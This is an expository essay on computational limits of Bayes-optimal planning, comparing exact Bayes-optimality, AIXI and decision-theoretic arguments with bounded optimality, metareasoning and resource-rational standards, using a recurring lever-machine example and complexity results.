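An agent can also do without a long memory if recent observations tell it enough. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, call a POMDP observable if different beliefs always lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. For some constant $\kappa>0$, any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ must satisfy

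$$\lVert Ob-Ob'\rVert_1\ge\kappa\lVert b-b'\rVert_1$$

where $Ob$ is the distribution of observations under belief $b$, and the norm adds up the absolute differences. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\kappa=1/2$.

Under this condition, an agent that starts with the wrong belief corrects it quickly. After $t$ steps, the expected error is at most $(1-\kappa^4)^t|S|$, so the agent can forget all but a recent window of actions and observations. The time needed to find a nearly optimal policy is then quasi-polynomial, which means the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size $n=1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, compared with $10^9$ for $n^3$ and $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. The theorem describes how the running time grows, but it does not provide a usable program, since with 1,000 states and $\kappa=1/2$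 the bound requires a window of about 180 steps to bring the error down to 0.01.

BAMDPs with more than one hypothesis are not observable in this sense. Observability requires at least as many observations as hidden states, but each hidden state of a BAMDP is a pair of a state and a hypothesis, and the agent sees only the state.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition that BAMDPs can meet. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the hidden state from the latest observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state. Over a window of about $\log(1/\delta)/\rho$ steps, at least one guess is correct with probability $1-\delta$. The agent does not know which one, so it tracks how likely each guess is to be the most recent correct one. This takes much less memory than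 storing the full history, and planning again takes quasi-polynomial time for a fixed $\rho$. Finding the best $\rho$ for a given problem takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best $\kappa$ is NP-hard.

In a BAMDP with $N$ hypotheses, the agent can see the state and guess the hypothesis at random, so $\rho$ is at least $1/N$. The new algorithm's running time then has an exponent proportional to $N\log(H/\varepsilon)$, while rounding beliefs gives an exponent proportional to only $N$. For BAMDPs, the new algorithm therefore does not improve on rounding unless single observations reveal a lot about the hypothesis.

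Handling a long list of hypotheses requires an assumption about the hypotheses themselves. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) assume that after every action in every state, any two hypotheses differ by at least $d$ in the probability they assign to some set of next states. The agent can then identify the true hypothesis after roughly $2\ln(N/\varepsilon)/d^2$ steps, with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm plans for every possible history up to that point and then follows the best policy for the most likely hypothesis. The number of hypotheses now affects the exponent only through its logarithm. But in the shop, where the two hypotheses differ by 0.2, the agent would need about 265 customers for an error probability of 1 per cent, and planning for every possible history of that length is impossible.

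The safe lever gives the same result under both hypotheses, so the lever problem does not meet this assumption. Chen and colleagues also prove a version that only requires the hypotheses to be distinguishable under an optimal policy. Both versions allow traps, because the algorithm plans the early, risky steps explicitly instead of learning by trial and error.

Golowich et al. and Chen et al. both prove that much faster algorithms are impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Chen et al. also prove, assuming only that P ≠ NP, that no algorithm for separated hypotheses can run in time polynomial in the problem size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/d$ together.

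The table lists each method's assumptions and running time. $C$ is the covering number, $I$ is the information horizon, $O$ is the set of observations, and $k$ is the number of samples per action.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent arms that change only when pulled, discounted rewards | Exactly Bayes-optimal | One small problem per arm |
| Short horizon $H$, access to a simulator (sparse sampling) | Near-optimal with enough samples | About $(k\lvert A\rvert)^H$, for any number of states |
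| Discounted rewards, ability to draw hypotheses (BAMCP) | Near-optimal in the limit | No finite bound |
| Prior made of independent counts (Kolter and Ng) | Near-optimal except on polynomially many steps, which may include a trap | One ordinary MDP per step |
| Finite information horizon, finite set of beliefs | Exactly Bayes-optimal | Number of beliefs × $I$, plus one MDP per hypothesis |
| Few reachable beliefs, discounted rewards | Within $\varepsilon$ | Polynomial in $C$ |
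| $\kappa$-observable | Within $\varepsilon$ | $(\lvert O\rvert\lvert A\rvert)$ to a power of order $\log(\lvert S\rvert H/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4$ |
| $\rho$-decodable | Within $\varepsilon$ | $(\lvert A\rvert\lvert O\rvert\lvert S\rvert H/\varepsilon)$ to a power of order $\log(H/\varepsilon)/\rho$ |
| $N$ hypotheses that differ by at least $d$ | Within $\varepsilon$ | $(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert)$ to a power of order $\log(N/\varepsilon)/d^2$ |

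## The view that exact Bayes-optimality remains the standard

Researchers usually judge an approximate planner by how close it comes to the Bayes-optimal policy, even when nobody can compute that policy. One view of rationality holds that this is the right standard. Hardness theorems show that the best policy is hard to find, but they do not make any other policy better. The shortest route through a thousand cities is still the shortest, however long it takes to find. On this view, an agent facing the lever machine should inspect it at once, even if it cannot work out that inspecting is the best choice.

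### Solving the problem with unlimited computation first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends "unbounded analysis", which asks how a program could solve a problem if it had unlimited computing power. The main example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a chess-playing machine, the Mechanical Turk, must have a person hidden inside. Poe was right about the Turk, but also argued that no machine could play chess, because each of a machine's steps follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position does not dictate the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. No computer could finish that search, so Shannon also described practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas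 before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Shannon's perfect chess program relied on a full search that made it useless for actual play, but it showed what playing chess involves. Yudkowsky concludes that people who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power do not yet understand it, and that faster computers will not help them. In Bayes-adaptive planning, the Bellman equation over beliefs corresponds to Shannon's full search, and methods such as BAMCP correspond to the approximations that make chess programs practical.

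Hutter makes a similar case for AIXI in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), calling it the "gold standard" for practical general-purpose programs and arguing that it leaves "only" computational problems to solve. He compares it to quantum electrodynamics, which is in principle a complete theory of chemistry. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. They mean that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although other agents can earn more in some environments. The AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth adds in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* that even the model's failures are useful, because an exact model lets researchers find out exactly where and why it fails.

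Yudkowsky also warns that mistakes in unbounded analysis are easier to miss because nobody can run the resulting program, and that unlimited computation may remove the difficulty one wanted to understand. For example, an agent could check its successor's design by simulating it exactly, but only if the agent were larger than the successor. This does not help an agent that wants to build something more capable than itself. In planning, unlimited computation removes the question of how long to think before acting.

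### Comparing policies when there are traps

Bayes-optimality can rank policies even when none of them makes regret vanish, which a standard that requires vanishing regret cannot do. Suppose the lever machine has no inspection option and the new lever is good with probability 0.8. An agent that knew whether the new lever was good would earn 18 on average, while the new lever gives 16 on average and the safe lever gives 10. Every policy has an expected regret of at least 2, and greater patience does not bring the average regret per day to zero. Every policy therefore fails the vanishing-regret standard, so the standard gives the agent no reason to prefer one lever. The Bayes-optimal choice is the new lever, which has the higher expected reward. If the probability were 0.3, it would be the safe lever, by 10 to 6.

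Minimising expected regret under the prior leads to the same choices, because each policy's expected regret is the same number minus its expected reward. The difficulty arises only when a standard requires regret to disappear.

### What the arguments from decision theory assume

Leonard Savage gave the best-known argument for maximising expected utility in 1954. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. One axiom is that a rational agent can rank all acts consistently. Another is that the choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same consequence. An agent that satisfies all the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, using a probability for every state and a utility for every consequence.

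Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, object that there are too many acts for any real agent to rank. Ten securities that each pay one dollar or nothing have 1,024 possible combinations of payoffs. If an act assigns a total from 0 to 10 dollars to every combination, there are $11^{1024}$ acts. An agent does not have to store the whole ranking if it can compare any two acts when it needs to, so the number of acts is not a strong objection by itself. But a single comparison can also be intractable.

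Bossaerts and colleagues illustrate this with a bag that holds at most 265 units of weight and ten items that differ in weight and value. The agent bets on which items belong to the most valuable selection that fits. Adding items in order of value per unit of weight gives a total value of 322, while the best selection is worth 375. Because nothing here is random, an ideal agent whose states include only arithmetically possible outcomes would bet correctly without trying any selections. In an experiment with problems of this kind, about 77 per cent of participants found the best selection in the easiest cases and about 7 per cent in the hardest.

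Defenders of Savage's theory often reply that people only need to choose *as if* they maximised expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that anyone whose choices always match the solution to an intractable problem has solved that problem. This is a good objection to the theory as a description of people, but it does not show that a bag worth 322 is as good as one worth 375, so it does not undermine the theory as a standard for choice.

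Other arguments hold that people with inconsistent preferences or probabilities can be exploited. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean offers three contracts to someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The candidate keeps paying to exchange one contract for another they prefer, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* presents the corresponding argument for probabilities. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whether or not it rains.

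That inconsistency is easy to see, but others are not. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to a complicated logical formula that is true for every setting of its variables. The agent would accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the formula is true, and it would be certain to lose money. But the buyer can't know that the bet is safe without establishing that the formula is always true, and no known method does this quickly for every formula. The argument ignores the computation that both the agent and the buyer would need.

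Complete-class theorems do not involve an exploiter, and Abram Demski's *Complete Class* presents them as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. Under mild conditions, if no other policy or random mixture of policies dominates a policy, it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. In the lever example, tossing a coin between the two levers on the first day and sticking with the result gives 15 on average if the new lever is good and 5 if it is bad. Inspecting first gives 18 and 9, so the coin toss is not optimal for any prior. The safe lever, the new lever and inspection are each best for some prior. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On expected utility, part 4* that this theorem supports expected-utility maximisation more broadly, while Dutch books mainly support the use of probabilities.

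The complete-class argument assumes that the agent can find and compare all available policies. In the switch problem, any combination of settings that satisfies every clause dominates, in long-run average reward, every combination that does not. An agent that always avoided dominated policies would therefore solve satisfiability. The theorem also leaves the choice of prior open, and it does not show that the agent has the beliefs that would make its policy optimal. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue more broadly that theorems like Savage's cannot justify the rule that one should maximise expected utility.

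### Ideals and requirements

Defenders of the ideal can accept that it seems unreasonable to require an agent to do what it cannot compute, because a standard for evaluating choices need not be an instruction. A chess coach can compare a beginner's move with the best one without blaming the beginner for missing it. The philosopher Julia Staffel takes this position about rational belief in *Unsettled Thoughts*. Staffel's theory measures how far someone's beliefs are from the ideal, but gives no guidance on how to change them. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, finds this disappointing, since people who fall short of the ideal might hope to use the theory to improve their reasoning. A theory of ideal rationality can coexist with a theory for agents with limited abilities, and Thorstad, who defends one of the latter kind, does not argue against the need for ideal epistemology.

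A related objection concerns logical omniscience. The laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet proved. Ian Hacking objected to this in 1967 and proposed a theory of probability for people who do not know all the consequences of what they know. Aaronson's estimate of 96 per cent for P ≠ NP, for example, is sensible, but if a proof exists either way, an ideal reasoner would already give the statement a probability of 0 or 1. Wolfgang Schwarz gives another example in *Bounded Rationality*. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side in chess can force a win or both can force a draw. If two ideal Bayesians cared only about the result, they would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

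Staffel replies by distinguishing a belief that the evidence supports from one reached by good reasoning. As Jackson explains, a student who becomes certain of an unfamiliar logical truth on a whim has the right belief for bad reasons, while a student who gives it a probability of one half has reasoned well but has the wrong belief. Jackson doubts that everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including those they could never work out. Even if it does support them all, on Staffel's reply the second student still reasoned better, and the ideal does not explain why.

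A Bayes-adaptive model has the same gap. It can represent an agent's uncertainty about whether the new lever is good, but not the agent's uncertainty about the result of a calculation it has not finished.

### How much depends on the prior

The Bayes-optimal policy is only as good as the prior, and an agent that acts on a bad prior may never get the evidence that would correct it. In pure prediction, evidence does correct a bad prior, because the agent sees the next item whatever it guesses. Changing the programming language that defines the agent's universal prior changes its number of errors by at most a constant.

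Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with a "dogmatic prior". They take any computable policy, however foolish, and add a hypothesis with a large prior weight. Under this hypothesis, as long as the agent follows the policy, the world behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect, but after any deviation the reward is 0 forever. Following the policy produces no evidence against the hypothesis, so its probability never falls. The agent deviates only if it expects almost no reward from continuing to follow the policy.

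In the lever example, a fairly small probability is enough to stop the agent from ever inspecting. Suppose it gives a probability of 26 per cent to the hypothesis that doing anything except pulling the safe lever, even inspecting, breaks the machine. Inspecting is then worth 0.74 × 13.5 = 9.99, just under the 10 from the safe lever. The agent therefore pulls the safe lever every day, and because every hypothesis predicted the reward it gets, the 26 per cent never changes.

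Leike and Hutter's other construction, the indifference prior, makes all actions equally good for an agent that counts rewards only over a fixed number of steps. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior under which AIXItl never acts. All of these priors are universal, meaning that they give every computable environment positive weight.

These results also affect a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, an agent's expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If the measure uses a different prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory".

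They also prove that no policy is dominated if every computable environment is possible. For any two policies, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second at the point where they first differ. Requiring an agent with AIXI's range of hypotheses to avoid dominated policies therefore rules out no policies. The complete-class argument works in the lever example because the agent considers only two hypotheses.

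One reply is to look for a natural programming language, in which strange environments do not have short descriptions. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to define one and failed. Requiring that programs translate easily to and from some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference language.

Another reply is to add exploration, for example through posterior sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends. But such an agent is no longer Bayes-optimal, and exploration is dangerous when there are traps. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when, by its own beliefs, they are very likely to lead to extreme losses. The prior matters much less without traps. If the agent can always get from any state of an MDP to any other and becomes ever more patient, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually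 does as well as an informed agent.

Defenders can also accept the dependence on the prior. The prior represents the agent's beliefs, and the standard identifies the best action given them. This position is consistent, but it weakens the claim that AIXI defines the goal for all practical systems. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of language may matter in practice.

### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

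In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one condition for an optimum, meeting the others may no longer be best. This result, the theory of the second best, applies to agents too. Suppose an agent facing the lever machine cannot tell red from green. If it copies the ideal agent's first move and inspects, it loses a day's reward and learns nothing, so it can expect at most 9 instead of 10.

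Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, gives the example of splitting a restaurant bill. An ideal reasoner never makes mistakes, so double-checking would be a waste of time, but real people should sometimes double-check. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, similarly shows that non-ideal agents do not always get the best results by following the rules for ideal agents when they form new beliefs.

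Staffel nevertheless argues that approximating the ideal can be beneficial. Coming second for a dream job brings no benefit, but partial knowledge of a foreign language is useful, and Staffel thinks coherence (agreement with the laws of probability) is like the language. According to Konek's summary of the result in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, there is some way of moving incoherent beliefs towards coherence that is guaranteed both to make them more accurate and to reduce the possible loss from a Dutch book. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change.

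The direction of the move matters. Take again the person who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, and measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors of the two probabilities:

| Probability of rain, no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry | Sure loss on one-dollar tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.10 |
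| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0 |

Lowering both numbers together helps whether or not it stays dry. Lowering only the second also makes the beliefs fully coherent, but less accurate if it stays dry.

Staffel's result guarantees that a beneficial move exists, but finding it can be intractable when there are many related statements. Giving a formula probability 1 is coherent only if the formula can be true, so even checking for coherence is at least as hard as satisfiability. An agent whose beliefs remain incoherent also needs another way to learn, because the usual form of Bayes' rule is not defined for such beliefs. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend a Dutch book argument to say what a good updating plan would achieve for such an agent.

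These results concern beliefs. The second-best objection applies to plans if "closer to the ideal" means taking more of the actions the ideal agent would take, as with the agent that cannot read the light. If the phrase means having a higher expected reward, the objection does not apply, because a closer policy is then better by definition. But the agent still has to be able to tell which policies have a higher expected reward.

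### What a bounded agent can use

Comparing two policies is often much easier than finding the best one. If an agent can draw hypotheses from its prior and simulate them, it can estimate a policy's expected reward by averaging over many runs. In the lever example, 1,000 simulated runs of "inspect, then pull the better lever" would usually give an average within 0.3 of the true 13.5, which is enough to rank the policy above just pulling either lever. Simulation is less reliable when the result depends on very rare, very large rewards.

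The expected reward of an informed agent is an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy. An uninformed agent can compute this bound by solving an ordinary MDP for each hypothesis and averaging the results, which gives 15 for the lever machine. If it has found a policy worth 13.5, it knows without solving the Bellman equation over beliefs that no policy can beat that by more than 1.5.

This bound can be too loose to help. In the switch problem, an informed agent can always start the machine. An uninformed planner that has found settings with a success probability of 7/8 may be unable to tell whether better settings exist.

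Expected reward under the prior also leaves out planning time. Suppose an agent needs three days to work out that it should inspect the machine, and earns nothing while it thinks. Its plan is then worth 0.9³ × 13.5, or about 9.84, so it would have done better to pull the safe lever from the start.

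## The view that the best program for the machine is the standard

Some theories of rationality count the time and effort of thinking as part of the result. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people "satisfice", meaning that they search until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level, rather than comparing every option. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which maximises expected utility, from type II rationality, which does so after deducting for the time and effort of thinking.

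Type II rationality requires the best sequence of computations before each decision, and finding that sequence can take more work than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this problem by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions.

### Bounded optimality

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility over a given range of environments:

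$$\ell_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal L_M}\sum_E p(E)\,V(\ell,M,E)$$

Here $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$, and $V(\ell,M,E)$ is the utility $M$ achieves by running program $\ell$ in $E$. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so slow computation lowers $V$ without a separate time penalty.

A best program always exists, because only finitely many different programs can fit in a finite machine's memory. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ programs, and at least one of these has the highest expected tournament score. Shannon's full search is not among the best, because it would run out of time on its first move.

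Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for an automated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. The sorter has several recognition procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. When time runs out, it uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20, 50 and 70 per cent of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1.

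| Time limit | Best program | Value per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter comes after exactly 6 seconds | The 5-second procedure | 0.5 |
| No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 | The 7-second procedure | 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35 |
| Next letter comes at a random time within 10 seconds | The 5-second procedure, alone or after the 2-second one | 0.25 |

When the deadline is random, running a quick procedure first can help because some answer is ready early. In the table this only produces a tie. But if the 2-second procedure were right 30 per cent of the time, running it before the 5-second one would be worth 0.30, more than any single procedure. In a simulation with 40 neural networks, when letters arrived at six a minute, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

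For several arrival patterns, Russell and Subramanian also give fast algorithms that find the best sequence. This is possible because the sorter's problem is so simple. Its procedures are known in advance, and one letter has no effect on the next. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs, so they also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $\ell$ meets it if there is some constant $k$ such that, for every other program $\ell'$ and all sufficiently complex environments,

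$$V^*(\ell,kM,n)\ge V^*(\ell',M,n)$$

where $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster and $V^*$ is the lowest value in any environment of complexity $n$. In other words, the program needs only a fixed speed-up to match its best competitor.

On a lever machine with $n$ new levers, a planner that goes through every possible belief has to handle $3^n$ of them, while a program that inspects levers one at a time until it sees a green light does almost no computation per day. If slow planning reduces reward, no fixed speed-up lets the exhaustive planner match the simpler program as $n$ grows, so the planner fails even this weaker standard.

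A single program can also handle a deadline that is not known in advance. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. If the real deadline is $t$, the first budget that is long enough is less than $2t$, and all the budgets up to and including it add up to less than $4t$, so a machine four times faster is enough. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the standard means little if the required speed-up is enormous.

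### Choosing what to compute

A program can also decide for itself how long to think. Metareasoning, or reasoning about what to compute, is a decision problem in its own right. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, describe it as an MDP in which the state is the list of results so far. The agent can run another computation at cost $c$, or it can stop and take the action that looks best. If $\mu_i$ is the expected utility of action $i$ when it stops and $N$ is the number of computations it has run, the agent maximises

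$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i\mu_i-cN\big]$$

For example, suppose option A succeeds half the time, and option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. A success is worth 1, and each simulation of B subtracts 0.001 from the result. After one successful simulation, B's estimated success rate rises to 5/9. One more simulation can at worst make the options look equally good again, so it cannot by itself give the agent a reason to switch to A. An agent that considers only the next computation therefore stops here, and its expected result is 0.527. An agent that continues until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two has an expected result of 0.546.

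Hay and colleagues show that this short-sighted rule never computes when the optimal policy would stop, but often stops too early. They also show that the value of knowing the truth about B limits how many simulations the optimal policy runs on average. That value is only 1/12, so the average is at most about 83. A single run can still be any length, because successes and failures can keep alternating.

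Scoring each option separately, as the Gittins index does, does not solve this problem in general. Suppose option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. The agent should examine option 1 first if a third option is worth 0, but option 2 first if the third option is worth 1, so no fixed pair of scores for options 1 and 2 gives the right order in both cases.

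This framework also reveals a weakness in UCT, the rule BAMCP uses to choose its simulations. UCT comes from bandit problems, in which trying a bad arm loses real reward. But simulating a bad action takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT simulates unpromising actions too rarely. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues' alternatives performed better in Go.

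### Resource rationality and default policies

Cognitive scientists use a similar standard to explain human behaviour. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) treats human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) formally defines the resource-rational heuristic as the one, among all those a given brain can run, that has the highest expected utility in its environment after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes. The restriction to one brain matches bounded optimality, and the time penalty comes from Good. Lieder and Griffiths use the standard to generate hypotheses about how people think, but do not expect people to meet it perfectly.

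*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. It starts from the ideal that an AI system should do what everyone affected would agree to in fair bargaining. Simulating the bargaining may take a lot of computation, so the system can also follow a stored rule. It should pick the method with the highest expected mutual benefit, minus a penalty for the computation the method uses. The result depends on how the designer converts computation into units of mutual benefit. If the penalty is large enough, the system should follow stored rules under this formula even when they serve the affected people badly.

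Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, measure cost in a different way. Their agent has a default policy $Q$, which it follows if it does not deliberate, and it pays for departing from it. It picks the probabilities $P(x)$ of its options that maximise

$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x)-\frac1\alpha\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The second sum is zero if $P$ equals $Q$ and grows as they diverge. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how cheap departures are. The solution is

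$$P(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}Q(x')\,e^{\alpha U(x')}}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero the agent keeps to its default, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the best option. In the lever example, the three plans are worth 10 (safe lever), 10 (new lever) and 13.5 (inspecting first). The probability of inspecting depends heavily on the default, with the rest of the default divided equally between the two levers:

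| Default probability of inspecting | $\alpha$ | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 42% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 94% |
| 1% | 1 | 25% |

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) shows that a simple search produces exactly these probabilities. The agent draws an option from its default policy and accepts it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x)-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The expected number of draws depends on how likely the default policy is to draw good options, but not on the number of options. It is about three in the second row of the table.

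Information cost is a poor measure of computing time for the planning problems in the hardness theorems. The search model counts evaluating a plan as one quick step, but in those problems evaluating even a single plan can be hard. Information cost also grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. If only one combination of 100 switches works, an agent whose default gives every combination equal probability needs about $2^{100}$ draws to find it. The information cost is 100 bits, only twice that of a search that takes $2^{50}$ draws.

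### A fixed rule for the lever machine

Suppose the agent's machine is too small to plan two steps ahead. Today the safe lever gives a reward of 1, the new lever gives 1 on average, and inspecting gives nothing. A program that compares only immediate rewards therefore never inspects, and it is worth 10. The fixed rule "inspect an unknown lever first, then pull the better one" is worth 13.5, and it requires no planning and no representation of probabilities or future rewards. Since 13.5 is the Bayes-optimal value, no program can do better, and the rule is bounded-optimal for this machine.

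The same rule can lead to a bad action in a particular case, such as when the light is broken. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests judging AI agents by whether each decision is reasonable given the information, time and resources available when they made it. Bounded optimality is more lenient about single decisions, because it allows a program to handle some cases badly if it does best over the whole range.

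### The cost of finding the best program

An agent that accounts for the cost of thinking should, it seems, also account for the cost of deciding how much to think, then the cost of that decision, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues state this regress objection formally. Maximising utility minus the cost of thinking, $U-C$, is the same kind of problem as maximising $U$, and solving it has a cost that $C$ leaves out. They conclude that an agent can use metareasoning but cannot fully account for its own resources. In their theory, the agent tries to maximise $U$ until something interrupts it at an unpredictable moment. To an outside observer, its choices look like a compromise between utility and cost, although the agent never calculated one.

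Bounded optimality ends the regress because $V$ already accounts for the time and computation the program uses, including for any metareasoning. The program does not have to show that it is the best one. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, objects that the designer then has to find the best program, which is usually intractable too. Das still considers bounded optimality the right goal, since a designer has to solve the problem only once, while an agent would have to solve it at every decision.

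Results by Conitzer and Sandholm indicate how hard the designer's problem can be. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given amount of time on each city. The most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city and save 4 units. Dividing time in this way is NP-complete in general, although it is easy if each additional hour on a city always saves less than the one before. Choosing which actions to evaluate before picking one is NP-hard, and their State Disambiguation game is PSPACE-hard.

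Conitzer and Sandholm do not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning, and some useful cases are easy. Suppose an agent is choosing between an option with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate, which it can simulate. It initially considers all values of the unknown rate equally likely, and each simulation reduces its utility by $c$. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy never runs more than $1/(4c)-3$ simulations, or 247 when $c = 0.001$. A computer can find this policy in time proportional to $1/c^2$.

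### Dependence on the machine and the environments

A program that does well in one range of environments can do badly in another. If the light on the lever machine is broken, the inspect-first rule is worth only 9, just as it is for an agent that cannot tell red from green. The rule still beats always pulling the safe lever if more than two machines in nine have a working light. On a machine with twenty new levers, inspecting all of them before pulling any is worth only 2.4, because the rewards start after twenty days. Inspecting only until the first green light is worth 16.4.

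The designer's probabilities for environments therefore play the same role as the prior of a Bayes-optimal agent, and a dogmatic prior can again produce an agent that never inspects. Das recommends testing programs on tasks that are as realistic as possible and using the best known program for them. This advice is practical, but the best known program may be far from the best possible one.

Such tests are harder to interpret for a general-purpose agent. Das points out that the best program for a wide range of tasks may use an inferior method on every one of them, because the tasks share the same memory and computing time. Poor performance on one task is therefore weak evidence that the program is badly designed. Under asymptotic bounded optimality, the verdict depends less on the machine, since changing the machine's speed by a fixed factor does not affect it, but it still depends as much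 on the environments.

### Whether a suitable cost can justify any behaviour

Ortega and colleagues observe in a footnote that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. An agent that never inspects the lever machine looks irrational, but if we subtract 4 units for the mental effort of inspecting, the value of inspecting falls from 13.5 to 9.5 and pulling the safe lever becomes resource-rational. A bad policy can also count as optimal if we restrict the machine that runs the agent instead of penalizing effort. If that machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal for it, however badly the program performs.

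The objection is strongest when the costs are inferred from the same behaviour they are supposed to explain. Suppose an agent inspects the lever machine half the time. Ortega and Braun's formula can fit this behaviour with an even default over the three plans and $\alpha=0.2$, or with a default of inspecting 1 per cent of the time and $\alpha=1.3$. Doubling all the rewards would distinguish the two, because the formula then predicts that the agent will inspect 67 per cent of the time in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. A cost model can therefore be tested if its parameters stay fixed when the problem changes.

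Measured running times and hardness theorems also limit the penalties that a theory can plausibly assign to computation. Liu contrasts models of the optimal departure from Bayesian choice with models of what a procedure can compute at all. If a theory assigns the same small penalty to solving any satisfiability problem, nobody knows how to build a machine that fits it.

### Letting evolution or training do the search

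Defenders can answer the intractability objection by pointing out that the agent need not search for its own program. Das suggests that evolution may have made the human brain nearly optimal for its environment, and engineers train neural networks by searching through possible programs. Even a search that takes a great deal of computation can be worthwhile because the agent uses its result many times. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's definition leaves out the computation saved by reusing a result.

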